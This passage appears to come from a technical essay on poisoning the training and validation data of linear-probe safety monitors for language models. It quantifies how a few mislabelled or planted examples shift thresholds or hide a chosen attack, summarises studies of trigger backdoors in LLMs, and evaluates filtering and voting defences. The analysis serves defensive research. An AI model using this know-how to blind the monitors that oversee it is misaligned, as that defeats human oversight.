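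Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless texts and 4 for attacks. With the threshold halfway between the averages, at 2, the monitor catches 97.7% of attacks. If someone replaces 10% of the positive training examples with ones that score 40 higher, the average positive score rises to 8 and the threshold to 4, so the monitor catches only half of genuine attacks. With 20% replaced, the threshold rises to 6 and the monitor catches 2.3%. The probe's direction doesn't change, so its AUC on clean test data stays the same.

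Moving examples the other way makes the monitor useless because it flags more harmless texts than most companies could review. If 5% of the positives score 40 lower than they should, the threshold drops to 1 and the monitor flags 16% of harmless texts instead of 2.3%.

Many developers instead set the threshold by limiting the false alarm rate on a validation set of supposedly harmless texts. This method is easier to poison because it takes no extreme examples. Suppose the limit is 1%. With clean data, the threshold is 2.33 and the monitor catches 95% of attacks. If 2% of the validation texts are really attacks, flagging half of them would already reach the limit. The threshold therefore rises to about 4, and the monitor also misses half of the attacks in use. In general, if a share c of the validation set consists of hidden attacks and the limit is f, the monitor can catch at most a share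 f/c of similar attacks, however good the probe is. With c = 5% and f = 1%, it can catch at most one in five.

This flaw is also one of the easiest to find. The hidden attacks are the highest-scoring texts in the validation set, so a developer with 10,000 texts can read the top 200 and remove any attacks before setting the threshold. The check works only if the probe's direction is sound, because a probe trained to score certain attacks low won't rank them near the top.

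### A handful of positive examples

For rare kinds of misbehaviour, a developer may have thousands of harmless examples but only a few of the behaviour itself. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples. The probes did better with all the available negatives than with only as many negatives as positives. Averaged over the five best probes, 1,750 negatives raised the AUC for spam by 0.045, and 340 negatives raised it for dishonesty by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains almost vanished.

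They didn't test wrong labels, but with five positives, one bad example is 20% of the class. For a difference of means, that is the same fraction of bad positives as 160 out of 800, but the single example can do more harm because there are no other bad examples to partly cancel its effect. Their linear probes also weight the classes equally. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts 350 times as much as each negative, so one mistake among the positives can do as much damage as hundreds among the negatives.

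Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write extra positives based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. If one of the five originals is bad, its variations are likely to be bad too. About 20% of the resulting ten or a hundred positives would then still be bad, and the variations may look like independent evidence.

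If 1% of the 1,750 negatives, which are supposed to show honest behaviour, were undetected dishonest examples, there would be about 17 of them, more than three times the number of known positives. They would shorten a difference of means by only 1%, so the direction would be fine, but they could account for all the false alarms that a 1% limit allows. A person can read the five positives carefully, which is more practical here than any statistical defence. Reading 1,750 negatives takes longer, but a first version of the probe can help by ranking them.

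### Harm on average and harm to one case

Security researchers were poisoning linear classifiers long before anyone probed a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov trained classifiers on 100 images to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. Adding a single image designed to do as much damage as possible raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They found this image by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing it slightly in a direction that raised the classifier's error on other images and then retraining the classifier.

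That attack is meant to lower overall accuracy, which a developer with a clean test set would notice. An attacker who wants a monitor to miss a particular request has no reason to lower the monitor's overall accuracy. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) therefore measure an attack's success separately from the model's performance on clean data. They also measure efficiency separately, by relating the damage to the amount of data the attacker has to change.

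A poisoning attack on a difference-of-means probe can succeed with little effect on the probe's performance on clean data. Suppose the clean vector v has length 4 and the threshold is at the midpoint between the two class means. An attack text's activation a lies 4 units from the negatives' mean along v and 40 units perpendicular to it, because of the text's particular subject. An attacker replaces a share δ of the negatives with copies of this text. Each copy pulls the negatives' mean towards the text and turns the probe's direction away from it. The text's score, v · a, falls by about δ times its squared distance from the negatives' mean, which is 4² + 40² = 1,616. The score was originally 8 above the threshold, so δ = 0.5% is enough to make the probe miss the text.

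In a dataset with 800 negatives, that is four copies. The vector turns by only 3 degrees, and the scores of unrelated attacks hardly change. Near-copies would work almost as well if their activations lie close together. A test set with 1,000 attacks might contain one that resembles the target, so the measured detection rate would fall by 0.1 percentage points.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how many training labels an attacker must change to flip one chosen prediction. The attacker can't add or edit examples and knows only that the victim's classifier is linear, not how it is trained. Finding the smallest number is NP-complete, so they compute an upper bound. They add many copies of the target example with the desired label, train a classifier, and count how many of the original training examples it gets wrong.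 Changing the labels of those examples makes the whole dataset agree with a classifier that gives the desired prediction.

Across 15 datasets, the average bound ranged from 1% to 31% of the labels. In one case, changing two of 1,404 labels was enough for some linear classifier to fit the data and classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The table includes the digit dataset and the five datasets that represent each text by a vector from the language model BERT, which makes classifiers trained on them similar to probes.

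| Dataset | Training labels | Average label changes | Chosen prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 11 (0.8%) | 17% |
| Essays | 11,678 | 351 (3.0%) | 22% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 891 (9.3%) | 54% |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 1,142 (16.5%) | 97% |
| Emotions | 11,678 | 2,153 (18.4%) | 97% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 3,795 (21.1%) | 99% |

The last column matters because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, not that ordinary training will find it. For the digits, retraining on the changed labels gave the attacker's answer 17% of the time, so the smallest numbers in the table make the attack look easier than it is.

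The large numbers probably overstate how many labels an attack needs to change. They include training examples that an ordinary classifier would also get wrong, which are common in a noisy dataset. An older method that uses knowledge of the victim's classifier needed only 344 label changes on average for the tweets, or 1.9%, and succeeded 55% of the time after retraining. If a monitor's design is public, a few percent of the labels is a more realistic estimate than a fifth for a targeted attack.

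### A fixed number or a fixed share

For a difference of means, the number of bad examples an attacker needs grows with the dataset. The attacker in the earlier example, who needed four copies, would need 40 if there were 8,000 negatives. This does not seem to hold for language models themselves. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data in which a trigger phrase precedes gibberish, so that the trained model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

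The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents but failed with 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests that came with a trigger.

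A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model no evidence against the planted rule. A large network can also learn the rule without changing much else. A difference of means, by contrast, is a single direction, and every clean example helps determine it.

Clean examples that a lightly regularised logistic probe already classifies with confidence have little effect on its fit, so adding more of them dilutes a planted example less than it would in a mean. As long as there are fewer examples than dimensions, a single mislabelled copy of the target can be enough to make the probe misclassify the target, because the probe can memorise that copy whether the dataset has 100 texts or 1,000.

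Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, work out the case of ridge regression with a trigger. They move a share ε of the examples by a distance R in one direction and change their labels from −1 to 1. With hardly any regularisation and a variance of 1 in every direction, the average output on new examples that contain the trigger is

2εR² / (1 + εR²).

For R = 5, this is 0.05 at ε = 0.1%, 0.40 at 1% and 1.0 at 4%. The effect at first grows in proportion to the share of poisoned examples. It then levels off because those examples add variance along the trigger's direction, and the regression gives less weight to directions with more variance.

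When the clean labels are unrelated to the data, the trigger only has to stand out from random variation in the output, which is about √(d/n) when n is much larger than d. Ten times as many clean examples therefore require only about three times as many poisoned ones. A trigger that hides attacks from a working monitor is harder to plant because it must cancel the high score the attack would otherwise get, which requires poisoning a fixed share of the data.

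Granziol and Flynn's results also complicate the advice to regularise strongly. A stronger penalty protects against random flips, but they found that it tends to make a trigger more reliable in realistic settings, with about 1% of the data poisoned. The penalty weakens the trigger's average effect but apparently reduces the random variation in the output even more.

### Removing suspicious examples

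*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training. The simplest ones act before training and remove suspicious examples, such as texts far from the rest of their class or texts whose nearest neighbours have a different label.

Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang defeated several such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). They placed the poisoned examples close together, so that each had neighbours with the same label, and searched only among examples that the filters would accept. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a linear spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%, and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Their goal was to lower overall accuracy. A targeted attack should be easier to hide because it needs fewer examples.

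In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed a check for triggers. For each class, they compute the direction in which a trained network's activations vary most and delete the examples that lie furthest along it. The method is similar to the filter for robust means, but it runs on activations from a network that has already learned to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. People who train probes usually leave the language model unchanged, so it has not learned this separation.

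The four copies from the earlier example add a variance of about 8 along their own direction. If text length has a variance of 144, the method will delete unusually long or short texts and keep the copies. Granziol and Flynn similarly expect that in linear regression, a small share of slightly altered examples will leave no visible outlier in the data's covariance. They suggest looking instead at how the model's error responds to changes in its input. But for a linear probe with one output, this only reveals the weight vector w, which the developer already has. Someone would still have to recognise that w contains something it shouldn't.

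Sever, an algorithm that Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues presented in 2019, removes training examples with outlying gradients. It trains the classifier, computes each example's gradient, filters the gradients much as in robust mean estimation, and trains again on the remaining examples. In logistic regression, a clean text that the probe classifies correctly has a gradient near zero, even if its length is unusual, while mislabelled copies of one attack all have large gradients in the same direction. On a spam dataset with 1% of the examples corrupted, the error was 7.4% with Sever and 13.4–20.5% with other defences, compared with 3% on clean data.

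Sever can only detect examples that still have a noticeable gradient. Once a lightly regularised probe has memorised a wrong label, that example's gradient is nearly zero, so Sever is likely to miss it. A stronger penalty keeps the gradient large enough to detect. Like the guarantees for robust means, Sever's guarantee assumes many more examples than dimensions, and it limits the overall loss rather than the error on any single request.

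### Votes from separate groups

Another kind of defence limits the effect of bad examples without having to find them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate groups by a fixed rule, train one classifier on each, and combine their predictions by vote. A bad example can affect only the classifier trained on its own group.

Suppose 21 probes, each trained on a separate group of examples, vote 17 to 4 that a text is an attack. Changing one training example can flip at most one vote, so after six changes the vote is at worst 11 to 10 and the text is still flagged. A seventh change could reverse the result. In general, a vote of A to B among an odd number of probes is safe against up to (A − B − 1)/2 changes.

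If the rule assigns texts to groups by their content, editing a text may move it to another group and affect two votes, so the certificate for a 17 to 4 vote covers only three edits. The certificate also depends on setting each probe's threshold and penalty from its own group's data alone. If all 21 probes share one validation set, a few bad examples there can shift every vote at once.

Even a unanimous vote of 21 groups protects against only ten changes, or 1.25% of an 800-example dataset. Protecting against changes to 10% would take a unanimous vote of 161 groups, with about five examples in each.

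Small groups also make worse probes. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 language models with between 32 and a million labels. They found that the error, defined as 1 minus the AUC, roughly follows

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N),

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, and E(N) is the error that remains with unlimited labels. For Qwen2.5 models and the task of telling true statements from false ones, the constant B is 3,400. With the 72-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an error of 0.21 for 800 labels and 0.46 for the 38 labels in each of 21 groups, where 0.5 is chance.

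A majority vote of 21 weak probes can be much more accurate than any one of them, so the final decisions may lose less accuracy than this suggests. But weak probes tend to produce close votes, and a vote of 12 to 9 is safe against only one bad example. Probes on smaller models would do worse still. In separate fits for each model, Wu and Wei found that a probe on the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, needs 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, while a probe on the largest needs 240.

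The accuracy lost by splitting the labels into groups depends on the task. These figures are for a difficult dataset and an elaborate probe that reads every layer. The simple last-token probe approaches its lowest error with fewer labels. Wu and Wei found that probes were already close to perfect with 32 labels on some public safety datasets, so using 21 groups of 38 labels would reduce accuracy only slightly on those datasets.

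A developer with only five positive examples could train five probes, each on one positive and a fifth of the negatives. If all five probes flag a text, no two bad examples could have changed the result. But each probe depends on a single positive example, and if one probe fails to flag the text, the result is protected against only one bad example.
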